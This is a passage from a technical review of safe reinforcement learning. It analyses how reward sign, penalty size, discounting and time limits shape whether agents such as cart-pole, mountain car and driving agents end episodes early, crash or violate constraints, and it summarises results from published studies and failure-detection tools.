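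Freire and colleagues illustrate the effect of the reward's sign with two three-state tasks. The agent moves from the first state to the second, and from there it can go back or enter a terminal state. An episode lasts at most ten moves. Every state has a reward of +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−. Counting one reward per move, an agent that goes back and forth until the limit has a return of 10 in the first task and −10 in the second. An agent that terminates as soon as possible has a return of 2 or −2. The optimal policy is therefore to keep going back and forth in EarlyTerm+ and to terminate as soon as possible in EarlyTerm−. The tasks do not label the terminal state as safe or unsafe, but if it were a crash, only the sign of the reward would determine whether the optimal agent crashed.

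An experiment with a balancing task confirms that subtracting a constant from the reward can make falling attractive. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, trained two algorithms to balance a double pendulum, a task that normally earns up to 10 per step. With the usual reward, they reached average scores of about 5,500 and 8,700. When Kobayashi subtracted 10 from the reward on every step, so that it was never positive, both scored about 36 on the original scale, equivalent to roughly four steps of balancing. The agents were following the altered reward, because a fall shortens the episode and a quick fall therefore gives a higher return than balancing for a long time. The subtraction thus changes the optimal policy, although the paper describes it as leaving the policy unchanged.

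Kobayashi also tested a real robot, a chain of five actuators that hung from a bar and had to swing in a coordinated way. Its reward was always negative, and the episode ended as a failure if a motor drew too much current. With the standard method, which assigns a value of 0 to everything after termination, the robot learned to reach this failure as quickly as possible. With a method designed to underestimate the value after termination, it learned the swinging motion instead. Each method had only three training runs, but the result agrees with the simulations and the theory.

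An agent may also fall when the reward does not favour falling. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examines a single pendulum that is penalised for tilting and for effort, in episodes that end if it tilts too far. Ending episodes early creates a false optimum, where a policy that lets the pendulum fall does better than its close neighbours but worse than a different policy. A learning algorithm that improves by small steps can get stuck there, which is a form of learning error. The paper recommends positive rewards between 0 and 1 as a default, and also mentions a bonus for every step survived or a penalty for termination.

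Negative rewards can encourage risk even when the agent cannot end the episode by entering an unsafe state. Rudin and colleagues note that a constant penalty for distance from a target makes it optimal to arrive as fast as possible, which leads to needlessly aggressive and dangerous movements.

Some robot designers keep the reward positive for this reason. *SoloParkour* (2024), which builds on *CaT*, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and replaces negative totals with zero. Otherwise, the robot could benefit from a violation that cuts off future rewards. A safety cost that counts unsafe steps can have the same problem, because a robot can stop adding to the count by falling and ending the episode. In *LOCU* (2026), a method for training robots under several constraints at once, the simulator holds the state and reward fixed after a fall until the planned end of the episode, so the robot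 gains nothing by ending the count early.

### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

The sign of the reward can matter even when no designer has chosen it. In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that an action came from the expert. One common formula for the agent's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative.

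*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) describes two biases that depend on the sign of the reward. Positive rewards can cause survival bias, in which the agent prolongs the episode even if it should finish a task. Negative rewards can cause termination bias, in which the agent ends the episode as early as possible, even if this means failing.

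Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, had earlier identified the problem with a small example. An expert reaches a goal in two moves, while an agent makes the first move, goes back once and then follows the expert's path. Their formula gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move, 0 for going back and 0.477 for the final move. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 0.77 and the detour has 1.06, so the agent can earn more than the expert by taking longer to reach the goal.

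Jena and colleagues calculate how short-sighted an agent would have to be to avoid survival bias. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives R for every expert action and 0 for any other. One move from the goal, the agent can finish for a return of R, or alternate indefinitely between a wrong action and a right one for a return of γR/(1 − γ²). Alternating returns at least as much as finishing once γ reaches about 0.618, and almost 50 times as much at γ = 0.99, so a longer horizon strengthens the survival bias.

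In Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, the same bias helps. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step and learned nothing from the expert. It still learned some of the task, reaching about a third of the expert's score, because falling meant losing future reward.

Freire and colleagues found that the bias can differ between programs that implement the same algorithm. They tested three versions of GAIL, all given demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random in EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. A good result on one such task may therefore show only that the bias suited that task.

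Jena and colleagues also tested tasks in which an episode can end in success or failure. In one, the agent had to open the red door among four, but opening any door ended the episode. With a constant negative reward and no information from the expert, the agent went to the nearest door. It opened the red one in about a quarter of episodes during training and in 38% of the final tests.

In another task, the agent had to cross a room with lava near the walls, and touching either the lava or the goal ended the episode. With positive rewards, every episode ran to the time limit, so the agent touched neither the lava nor the goal. With a constant negative reward it reached the goal in 65% of tests, and with a trained negative reward in 85%. The reward log D − log(1 − D) raised this to 97%, because it is positive for actions that resemble the expert's and negative for those that do not. The percentages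 come from three training runs with 20 tests each, so the gap between 85% and 97% is less certain than the failure of positive rewards.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of using the usual zero. In tests by Jena and colleagues, this was not enough when an episode could end in several ways. The agent opened the red door in only 26% of tests, probably because the method did not distinguish successful endings well from failed ones.

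### Harm that arrives late

A longer horizon can deter an agent from an unsafe state that follows long after the action that caused it, because a shorter horizon discounts the penalty too heavily. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives 500 steps later is discounted to 100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66. An action that earns 1 now and leads to this penalty has a total value of about +0.34, so the agent prefers it to an action worth 0. At γ = 0.999, the same penalty is discounted only to about 61, so the agent avoids the action.

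The discount factor applies per step, so its effect also depends on how finely the simulator divides time. The car that brakes too late hits a pedestrian 1.4 seconds afterwards. If a step lasts 0.02 seconds, the collision is 70 steps away, and at γ = 0.99 its penalty keeps about half its weight. If a step lasts 0.001 seconds, the collision is 1,400 steps away and a penalty of 100 is discounted to less than 0.0001, so the agent has almost no reason to brake in time, even though the physical danger is the same.

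Discounting can also lead an agent to delay penalties it cannot avoid. The robot in Rudin and colleagues' experiments received small penalties for effort and abrupt movement, which were larger while it walked. Since later penalties counted for less, it learned to wait and then run to the target at the last moment. Rudin and colleagues countered this with a penalty for standing still far from the target.

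A time limit can remove delayed harm from the return entirely. In Pardo and colleagues' "Last Moment" task, an agent can jump into a trap for a reward of 1, but then receives −1 on every remaining step. The optimal agent jumps on the last step and avoids the later losses. If the designer wants a policy for indefinite use and the agent keeps counting future rewards past the cut-off, the trap is worth −100 at γ = 0.99 and the agent stays out.

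Raising the discount factor γ makes delayed harm count for more, but it can also make learning harder. In Pardo and colleagues' tests with γ = 1, agents that did not know the remaining time often became much worse during training. On Hopper, one such agent learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying upright. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* adds that longer horizons allow more strategies and can create more false optima. A higher γ may therefore make the safe policy optimal without ensuring that the agent learns it.

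The effect of a longer horizon depends on the conditions as follows:

| Condition | Effect of a longer horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards are positive and a violation ends the episode | Safer: the agent has more future reward to lose | Original calculation: the slow action wins above γ ≈ 0.996 |
| The same, with a time limit that the agent knows | Safer early on, but the risk in the final steps remains | Original calculation: fast for the last 224 steps; Hopper's dive in Pardo and colleagues |
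| Rewards are negative and a violation ends the episode | More dangerous: the violation stops more losses | Original calculation; proof by Martin and colleagues; experiments by Kobayashi |
| The episode continues and each violation has the same penalty | No change in the better action, but more violations in total | Original calculation: 63% chance of at least one in 1,000 steps |
| One violation brings a lasting gain | More dangerous: the gain eventually exceeds the penalty | Original calculation: the barrier pays off after 500 steps |
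| Harm follows long after the action | Safer: the penalty keeps more of its weight | Original calculation: 0.66 at γ = 0.99, about 61 at γ = 0.999 |
| A violation brings no gain at any point | No change in the optimal policy | Loose constraints in Sun and colleagues |

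## Cart-pole and mountain car: what the rewards imply and what trained agents did

Cart-pole and mountain car are small enough that we can work out which behaviour their rewards favour and compare it with what trained agents did. The data come from two studies by Zolfagharian and colleagues, each known by the name of its tool. STARLA (2022) searches for episodes in which a trained agent reaches an unsafe state, and SMARLA (2023) predicts such episodes while the agent is running.

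Both studies use the older cart-pole limit of 200 steps. The only violations they count in these two tasks are leaving the track in cart-pole and crossing the left-hand border in mountain car, as described earlier. Crossing the border also ends the episode. Zolfagharian puts this border at the usual x = −1.2. The other rules are standard, except that crossing the border gives a reward of −200, which can be read in two ways.

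### Cart-pole: leaving the track is costly, drifting is free

Each step in cart-pole earns +1 and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, so an agent whose cart leaves the track on step 120 loses 80 potential points. The optimal policy therefore keeps the pole up and the cart on the track until step 200 from any state where this is possible, even without a separate penalty for failure.

The reward, however, is the same everywhere on the track. If a cart starts at the centre and drifts right at 0.5 units per second with its pole upright, it reaches 2.0 after 200 steps, or four seconds. This is inside the limit of 2.4, so the episode earns the maximum return of 200. With the current limit of 500 steps, the same policy leaves the track around step 240 and earns less than half the maximum. Any steady drift below about 0.6 units per second is optimal under the shorter limit, but only a drift below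 0.24 is optimal under the longer one. A policy can therefore be optimal over 200 steps and still leave the track if the episode continues. Partial-episode bootstrapping makes the cart's final position matter, because the agent also counts the reward it expects after step 200, which is lower near the edge.

The optional reward is 0 on ordinary steps and −1 on failure, so without discounting, an agent's return does not depend on when it fails. Its average return is minus its probability of failing before the time limit. Suppose one policy drops the pole on step 190 in every episode, while another lasts all 200 steps nine times in ten and fails on step 50 otherwise. The first policy has the higher average return under the default reward (190 against 185), but the second does better under the optional reward (−0.1 against −1). Neither reward distinguishes between dropping the pole and leaving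 the track.

### Mountain car: how much run-up the car needs

The car has to back up the left slope to reach the flag, so it has to move towards the border. The equations of motion show how far. If the car starts at rest at x₀ and accelerates right the whole way, its velocity v at position x is approximately given by

½v² = 0.001 (x − x₀) − (0.0025/3)(sin 3x − sin 3x₀)

The first term is the work done by the engine and the second is the work done against gravity. The car reaches the flag only if the right-hand side stays positive along the whole route. The critical point is x ≈ 0.39, not the flag at 0.5, because beyond 0.39 the slope is gentle enough for the engine to climb without a run-up. From x₀ = −0.83 the car falls just short of this point and rolls back. The threshold starting position is about −0.847.

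Iterating the exact equations confirms this. A car starting at rest at −0.85 passes the critical point slowly, at a speed of about 0.004, and reaches the flag after 83 steps. From about −0.92, it takes 49 steps. Both positions are well short of the border, so the agent can succeed without a violation.

The car still has to reach such a position, and the manoeuvre that takes it there can also take it over the border. A car that starts at rest at −0.6 can accelerate right for 39 steps, reaching −0.15, and then left for 17. If it then accelerates right again, it slows down, turns round at −0.92 and reaches the flag on step 120, but if it keeps accelerating left, it crosses the border on step 74. It can still stop in time if it starts braking immediately after step 67, but after step 68 the state is irrecoverable.

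### When leaving by the border would pay

Since every step costs 1, the border is also a way to stop losing reward. Without discounting, crossing it gives a higher return than reaching the flag if

steps to the border + penalty < steps to the flag

From −0.6, the car takes 74 steps to drive off the edge and 120 to reach the flag, so driving off would give a higher total reward with any penalty below 46. Better-timed pushes would shorten both routes a little. With no penalty, driving off the edge would be an agent's best option from this position.

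The same reward, with the same small penalty, could favour a violation from one end of the starting range but not from the other. From −0.4, a car can accelerate left for 26 steps, then right, and reach the flag on step 89. If it only accelerates left, it gets no further than −0.96, so it would need an extra swing to cross the border. Crossing would save it few steps or none.

The actual penalty depends on whether −200 is the return for the whole episode or the reward for the last step, added to the −1s already collected. Zolfagharian and colleagues write in the earlier study that crossing ends the episode "with the lowest reward". This fits the first reading, since a car that runs out of time also gets a return of −200.

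The published averages point the same way. In the SMARLA study, the mountain car agent had a mean return of −126 and a mean episode length of 112 steps, and 279 of 2,200 sampled episodes crossed the border. The crossings came at about step 95, judging by the average time of the monitor's alarms and the average time left after them. These figures are enough to calculate the mean return that each reading implies:

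| Meaning of −200 | Return of a crossing on step 95 | Implied mean return |
|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty, for comparison | −95 | −112 |
| Return for the whole episode | −200 | −125 |
| Reward for the last step alone | −294 | −137 |

The first reading matches the average of −126 to within a point. The second would give −126 only if about 7% of episodes were crossings, rather than nearly 13%. The STARLA study reports almost the same averages, −125 and 112 steps, with a similar share of crossings, so its figures also fit the first reading better. This is an inference from rounded averages, and the agents' training code would show which reading is correct.

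If −200 is the whole return for an episode that crosses the border, crossing is no worse than running out of time. Without discounting, an agent that has not yet discovered the flag therefore loses nothing by crossing. With γ = 0.99, crossing on step 95 gives a return of about −102, somewhat worse than the −87 for a timeout, because the remaining penalty arrives all at once instead of being spread over later steps. The agent also can't predict the size of that penalty from its state, which doesn't include the elapsed time.

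An agent that can reach the flag loses many points by crossing under either reading. Episodes in the SMARLA sample lasted 112 steps on average, so those without a crossing must have averaged about 114. Crossing on step 95 saved roughly 19 steps but lost an extra 105 points even under the milder reading, so the reward did not favour the crossings.

### How often trained agents reached unsafe states

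In both studies, Zolfagharian and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents, froze their policies and ran them from random starting states. The policies always took the action with the highest Q-value, so random exploration did not cause the violations.

| Agent | Training steps | Average performance | Unsafe episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, STARLA | 50,000 | Return of 124 out of 200 | 1,789 of 5,441 | 33% |
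| Cart-pole, SMARLA | 70,000 | Return of 193 out of 200 | 215 of 2,200 | 10% |
| Mountain car, STARLA | 90,000 | Return of −125 | 390 of 2,948 | 13% |
| Mountain car, SMARLA | 90,000 | Return of −126 | 279 of 2,200 | 13% |

(The STARLA counts are averages over 100 samples that the researchers drew from a larger pool of episodes.)

In cart-pole, the agent with more training had a much higher return and less than a third of the violation rate of the agent with less training, as we would expect if the violations came from learning error.

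The comparison is weaker than it looks because it involves one agent from each study, and the two may differ in more than their amount of training. The researchers also sampled the episodes differently. A cleaner test would be to save copies of a single agent during training and run them all from the same starting states. The mountain car agents can't be used to isolate the effect of training, because they had the same amount of it and nearly the same results.

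The reward itself and the details of the failures are stronger evidence of learning error in cart-pole. The unsafe episodes in the SMARLA study ended at about step 145 on average, so each lost about 55 points. One episode in ten was unsafe, so these losses account for between five and six of the seven points by which the agent's average fell short of perfect. The agent had learned to keep the pole up, and most of its remaining failures came from running out of track.

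In one unsafe episode, the pole leaned to the right and the cart travelled a long way right between steps 40 and 50 to catch it, which used up the track. In a safe episode, the same agent pushed right as soon as the pole began to lean that way at step 60, and caught it over a much shorter distance. The agent could evidently make the correction in time but did not always do so.

Zolfagharian and colleagues instead attribute the large number of violations to the standard reward functions, which they say do not help to prevent this type of fault. They also point out that a cart gains no reward by crossing the limit. The cart-pole reward does discourage crossing, because an agent that leaves the track loses future reward. But it contains no penalty for crossing and treats a departure and a fallen pole alike, so an agent too poorly trained to avoid both has no reason to prefer the fallen pole,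 which is harmless. The lack of a penalty may have made the agents slower to learn, although neither study tested this, but it did not make leaving the track optimal.

The same holds for mountain car, except that the proof that a safe route exists covers only cars that start at rest in the usual range. If the random starts included cars already moving fast to the left, some crossings may have been unavoidable.

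### Searching for failures with STARLA

Running an agent at random finds rare failures slowly, so STARLA searches for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates. Each candidate is an episode, a list of states and actions. The search starts from 1,500 random episodes and favours those with a low return, those in which the agent's choice of action was uncertain, and those that resemble known unsafe episodes.

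A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, measures the resemblance. It would have little to learn from if every state counted as different, so STARLA groups states by their Q-values. It divides each Q-value by a chosen bucket size and rounds up. Two states belong to the same abstract state if the results match for every action. The classifier's only input is which abstract states occurred in an episode.

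The algorithm makes new episodes in two ways. It can join the first part of one episode to the second part of another where both are in the same abstract state. It can also change one state slightly, for example by shifting the cart, and run the agent from there. After at most ten generations, STARLA replays the resulting episodes to check that the agent really behaves that way.

When STARLA and random testing executed the same number of episodes, STARLA found an average of 2,367 unsafe episodes in cart-pole, compared with 1,789 for random testing, and 466 in mountain car, compared with 390. These averages are over 20 searches and do not count STARLA's initial random episodes towards the number executed. When Zolfagharian and colleagues counted those episodes too, STARLA found 2,861 unsafe episodes to random testing's 2,291 in cart-pole, and 657 to 591 in mountain car. The gain in mountain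 car is modest, since about 16% of the episodes that STARLA executed were unsafe, compared with 13% for random testing.

STARLA's counts are not failure rates, because the search deliberately looks for failures. Some of the replayed episodes also contain small jumps that the simulator would not produce by itself. If the agent picks a different action from the one in the spliced episode, the tool replaces the current state with the recorded one and tries again. The researchers defend this by noting that the two states were usually similar and that real sensors are imprecise.

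The search results are more useful for explaining failures than for counting them. A second set of decision trees learned rules that separate unsafe episodes from safe ones, with a median precision of about 99% in cart-pole. One rule covers the case described earlier, a cart near the right-hand limit with its pole leaning sharply to the right. It applies only if the cart has not already been right of centre with the pole nearly upright. An agent that passes through this calmer state has enough track left to recover, so under this rule the violation stems from an earlier failure to steady the pole.

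### Predicting failures with SMARLA

SMARLA uses the same ideas to monitor the agent. It reads the agent's Q-values, records which abstract states have occurred so far, and uses a random forest to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a violation. The variation among the individual trees' predictions gives a confidence interval around the estimate, and SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of this interval reaches 50%. It doesn't need access to the network's internal weights or the physical state of the environment.

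Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 new episodes per task:

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average step of the alarm | Average steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 41 | 104 |
| Mountain car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 21 | 74 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 4 | 3 |

In mountain car the monitor predicted every crossing, on average after less than a quarter of the episode and at the latest on step 38. An alarm at step 21 means that this policy tends to cross from such a position, though another policy could still avoid it. In the route from −0.6 worked out above, the car could still stop seven steps before the border. This is further evidence of learning error, and it makes the alarm useful because there is still time to act. However, the researchers let every episode run to its end, so they did not measure how many violations an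 intervention would have prevented.

The monitor performed worst on the third task, in which a car drives along a three-lane highway among other vehicles. The agent can change lanes, accelerate, brake or do nothing, and it can observe other vehicles only within a certain range. It receives 0.4 for driving at high speed, 0.1 for keeping to the right-hand lane and −10 for a collision, and the total is then rescaled to between 0 and 1. An episode ends after a collision or 30 steps, and a collision is the only violation. After 70,000 training steps, the agent drove for 29 steps on average, and 222 of 4,000 sampled episodes, or nearly 6%, contained a collision.

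These collisions are harder to attribute than the failures in the other two tasks. If the rescaling is linear, a collision scores about 0, a slow step in another lane 0.95 and a fast step in the right-hand lane 1. The collisions that the monitor predicted came at about step 7. A car that earned 1 point per step but crashed on step 7 in 5.6% of episodes would average 28.7 points per episode. A car that always drove slowly and never crashed would average almost the same, 28.6 outside the right-hand lane and 28.9 in it. After rescaling, the −10 is therefore a much weaker penalty than it looks.

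The optimal policy may well be fast and safe, in which case the collisions come from learning error. It may also lead to a few collisions, either because it trades some safety for speed or because a vehicle can appear too late to avoid. In one collision the researchers examined, the agent moved into the right-hand lane and accelerated to overtake, and then a slower vehicle appeared ahead. The probability of a violation began to rise at step 12 and passed 50% at step 14, but the agent kept closing in until it hit the vehicle. Testing a policy that brakes at step 12 in the same situation would show whether this collision was avoidable.

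### Risk and return when the cart has to stay in the centre

García and Fernández used a version of cart-pole in which drifting is not free. The reward for a step is

rₜ = 1 − (ς(φₜ) + ρ(xₜ))/2

where ς and ρ scale the pole's angle φ and the cart's distance from the centre to between 0 and 1. A centred cart with an upright pole earns 1, and a cart at the edge of the track with an upright pole earns 0.5. An episode lasts up to 10,000 steps, unless a failure of either kind ends it.

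Their algorithm started from a safe hand-written policy with an average return of 9,292 and tried to improve on it by adding random noise to the actions. Increasing the noise at first raised both returns and failures, but a further tenfold increase lowered the return while causing still more failures. As in the parking task, higher returns initially came with more violations, which could give the impression that the reward favours violations.

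During training at the noise level with the highest return, the agent failed 126 times in the first 4,000 episodes and 117 times in the next 8,000, so the failure rate fell from about 3.2% to 1.5%. Over the same period, the states it visited moved towards the centre of the track and the upright position, where the reward is highest. Early in training, some of these states were so close to the failure limits that a slightly different action was enough to cause a failure. By the end, the agent kept further away from these limits.

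The noise caused failures during training, but it was needed to find better policies. Those policies were safer than the early ones because the reward gives the agent a reason to stay away from both limits at every step. Under the standard reward, an agent loses nothing by approaching the edge of the track unless it crosses.

García and Fernández also tested the method that weighs return against the estimated probability of failure. When they set it to minimise risk alone, it had fewer failures after around episode 6,000, when it had learned to estimate the risk, but its return was low.

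### A safety rule that lets the pole fall

Minimising risk alone can have a stranger result. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) studies agents that receive no reward function and must infer one from an expert's demonstrations. In its version of cart-pole, a state is unsafe if the pole leans more than 20 degrees to one side while the cart is more than 0.3 units from the centre on the same side.

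The agent received 2,000 demonstrations, and in each one the expert balanced the pole for 200 steps without a violation. The agent learned to balance for 165 steps on average, but its policy had a 49.1% chance of a violation. It learned unsafe behaviour because the demonstrations contained no examples of what to avoid, so the inferred reward could be as high in unsafe states as in neighbouring safe ones.

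Zhou and Li then constructed the safest possible policy using a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event from a mathematical model of the task. This policy did not come from the demonstrations and had no reward to maximise. Its chance of a violation was 0.0%, and it balanced the pole for eight steps on average. It avoided violations by letting the pole fall near the centre of the track, where the rule does not apply.

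The rule is flawed, or at least insufficient, because it restricts where the pole may fall without requiring it to stay up. The definition of a violation in STARLA and SMARLA has the same gap, since an agent that always dropped the pole in the middle of the track would never commit a violation.

Zhou and Li's own method looks for a compromise. Whenever a learned policy exceeds a chosen limit on the probability of a violation, the model checker produces a set of trajectories that lead to unsafe states. The agent then has to infer a reward under which its behaviour resembles the expert's and differs from those trajectories. They applied the method to mountain car as well, with a speed limit near both ends of the track and 66 steps to reach the flag:

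| Policy | Cart-pole: chance of a violation | Cart-pole: steps balanced | Mountain car: chance of a violation | Mountain car: steps to the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| Limit of 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | Never arrives in time |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 | Not reported | Not reported |
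| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | Never arrives |

Zhou and Li calculated the chances of a violation from a model they built from sampled data, but measured the step counts in the simulator, so even 0.0% does not guarantee that the agent will avoid violations there. In cart-pole, a limit of 10% reduced the agent's chance of a violation from 49.1% to 7.2%, and it still balanced for 136 steps, just a sixth or so fewer than without a limit. Only the strictest limit halved its performance.

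Reaching the goal and staying safe conflict more directly in mountain car. The agent that learned from demonstrations alone accelerated up the left slope to gain as much height as possible, which broke the speed limit there. Slower policies broke the limit less often but took longer, and the slowest ran out of time. The safest policy stayed at the bottom of the valley.

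## How large a penalty for an unsafe state has to be

Zhou and Li set an explicit limit on the probability of a violation. A penalty limits this probability indirectly, through its size relative to the other rewards. If the penalty is too small, the optimal policy enters the unsafe state whenever doing so increases the total reward. If it is very large, the agent may learn slowly or not attempt the task.

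### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose a simple test of how much risk a reward function accepts. The tester chooses one option with a certain outcome, such as leaving a car parked, and one risky option, such as a drive that ends either at the destination or in a crash. The tester then finds the probability of success p at which both options have the same expected return:

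return of parking = p × return of arriving + (1 − p) × return of crashing

Suppose that arriving is worth 100, staying parked 0 and crashing −10. The equation becomes 0 = 100p − 10(1 − p), which gives p = 1/11, or about 9%. An agent that maximises this reward prefers driving to parking even if about 90% of its trips end in a crash. Larger penalties lower the crash rate at which the agent would rather stay parked:

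| Return of a crash | Highest crash rate at which driving beats parking |
|---|---|
| −10 | 91% |
| −100 | 50% |
| −1,000 | 9% |
| −10,000 | 1% |
| −1,000,000 | 0.01% |

A designer who will accept at most one crash per N arrivals has to make the loss from a crash N times the gain from arriving. Whether a penalty is large enough therefore depends on that gain. A penalty of 10 is severe if arriving earns 0.001 and negligible if it earns 100.

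A car rewarded for progress can score higher by driving, even if it is certain to crash, than by staying parked. If it earns 1 point for every 100 metres of a 10-kilometre trip and loses 10 points for a crash, it finishes with 40 points if it crashes halfway, compared with 0 if it stays parked.

A reward can fail this test without making crashing optimal, because driving safely to the destination may earn more than either alternative. But the size of the crash penalty still affects whether a competent driver should take a risk to save time. Suppose the agent earns 2 extra points for arriving a minute early by taking a shortcut. With the values above, it gains from the shortcut if the added risk of a crash is less than about 1.8 percentage points. If a crash were worth −1,000,000, the added risk would have to be less than two in a million.

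### What published driving rewards accept

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten in detail. They could calculate the necessary returns for nine of the ten reward functions. Seven of those gave a higher return to a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. The other two correctly gave the parked car the higher return, but still allowed a very high rate of crashes.

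Knox and colleagues converted each reward function's indifference point into kilometres per collision and compared it with figures for human drivers. For the lowest standard, they took the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much being over the legal alcohol limit raises the risk. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than these drunk teenagers. Even the most cautious function would still have scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they did. Its designers would have had to make the crash penalty at least 2,000 times as large to reach the teenagers' standard.

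The comparison is rough because the human figures are estimates and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say no one should judge by road safety standards. They also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the publications discounted future rewards during training.

Discounting could make the agent either less or more willing to risk a crash. In the first example, suppose that arrival comes at step 1,000 and a crash at step 500. Setting γ = 0.99 discounts the arrival so much more than the crash that the highest acceptable crash rate falls from 91% to about 6%. Suppose instead that the car earns 0.1 points on every step and loses 100 points for a crash at step 500. Without discounting, the drive scores 50 points less than parking. With γ = 0.99, it scores about 9 points more, because discounting shrinks the late crash penalty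 far more than the early rewards.

The review therefore shows that the stated rewards penalise crashes only lightly, but it does not show how the trained cars would drive. Most of the publications whose rewards encouraged particular driving habits did not report returns for their trained policies. Knox and colleagues point out that without those returns, it is hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from imperfect learning.

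How researchers chose these rewards may help explain the low penalties. Eight research teams described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A penalty chosen this way reflects one algorithm and one length of training. If the designer then trains the agent for longer, as Knox and colleagues suspect is usual, the agent may find risky behaviour that nobody saw during the adjustments and that earns more reward despite the penalty.

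Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many driving rewards used a fixed, hand-set penalty for any collision. A scrape in a car park then receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative they describe multiplies the penalty by 0.5 plus the square of the car's speed. With speed in metres per second, the penalty for a collision at 20 m/s is about 89 times the penalty for one at 2 m/s.

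A collision penalty can also fail because the agent loses reward while it waits. Abouelazm and colleagues discuss a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. The car may get more total reward by crashing than by continuing to wait.

### Large penalties and cars that refuse to move

One objection to a realistic penalty is that it would stop an agent from learning to drive. A beginner crashes often, so it may earn more reward by staying parked and never get the practice it needs. The walking robot that stops in front of an obstacle has the same problem.

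Suppose again that arriving is worth 100 and a crash is worth −1,000,000. An agent that crashes on half its trips loses almost 500,000 points per trip on average, so it stays parked. With a penalty of 50, the same agent gains an average of 25 points per trip and keeps practising. Once it crashes on 1% of trips, driving is better than staying parked for any penalty below 9,900.

Knox and colleagues reply that this is a training problem and doesn't justify a lenient reward. A designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The penalty reaches that value before training ends, so the early leniency doesn't affect which policy is optimal in the end. A permanently lenient penalty is also an unreliable solution, because how much leniency an agent needs depends on how well it currently drives.

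The argument is convincing for the final reward, although Knox and colleagues did not test a rising penalty. The method also relies on letting the agent crash at first for only a small penalty, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

### A penalty that outweighs every unsafe action

The indifference test starts with a reward function and finds how much risk an agent maximising it would accept. Thomas and colleagues instead calculate how large a penalty has to be for the optimal policy to avoid every avoidable violation. They assume that the agent's actions fully determine what happens next, and use H for the longest delay between entering an irrecoverable state and the resulting violation. All ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

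In this calculation, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C on every later step. With a discount factor of γ, this is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), which is 100 when C = 1 and γ = 0.99.

Consider an action that makes a violation unavoidable. The best the agent can hope for is the maximum reward on each of the next H steps, followed by −C on every step after that. Its return is therefore at most

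[r_max (1 − γᴴ) − C γᴴ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations forever. Even if it earns the minimum reward on every step, its return is at least

r_min / (1 − γ)

The penalty is large enough if the first amount is below the second. Both have the same denominator, so the condition is r_max (1 − γᴴ) − C γᴴ < r_min, which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

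The longer the delay H between the point of no return and the violation, the smaller γᴴ becomes and the larger the penalty has to be. For rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives these minimum penalties:

| Longest delay H | C at γ = 0.99 | Equivalent single penalty | C at γ = 0.999 | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 11 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 100 steps | 1.7 | 173 | 0.11 | 105 |
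| 500 steps | 151 | 15,120 | 0.65 | 649 |

Without discounting, a single penalty just above H would be enough in this case, because an agent can earn at most 1 point per step before the violation. Any amount above H in the table compensates for discounting. At γ = 0.99 and a delay of 500 steps, that amount is nearly all of the penalty.

The length of a time step has a similar effect. A car that needs 2.5 seconds to stop has a longest delay of about 125 steps if each step lasts 0.02 seconds, and C must then exceed about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. If each step lasts 0.001 seconds, the delay is 2,500 steps and C must exceed about 80 billion. The designer can avoid this by raising γ to about 0.9995, which keeps the discount per second the same and lowers the required C back to about 2.5.

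The formula can also give a negative number, which means that the agent needs no penalty. If every reward is 1, as in cart-pole without a time limit, any C above −1 is sufficient. Ending the episode is then enough, because the agent gets 0 from then on instead of 1 per step. If every reward is −1, C has to be greater than 1, because otherwise entering the unsafe state is no worse for the agent than avoiding it.

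A smaller penalty than the formula gives may be enough, because the derivation compares the best possible unsafe behaviour with the worst possible safe behaviour. If the agent can always earn 0.8 per step safely, replacing r_min with 0.8 in the second step of the derivation reduces C from 151 to about 29 at γ = 0.99 and H = 500. At H = 100, no penalty is necessary. However, to use the smaller figure, a designer has to know in advance how well a safe agent can perform.

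### The bound in robot experiments

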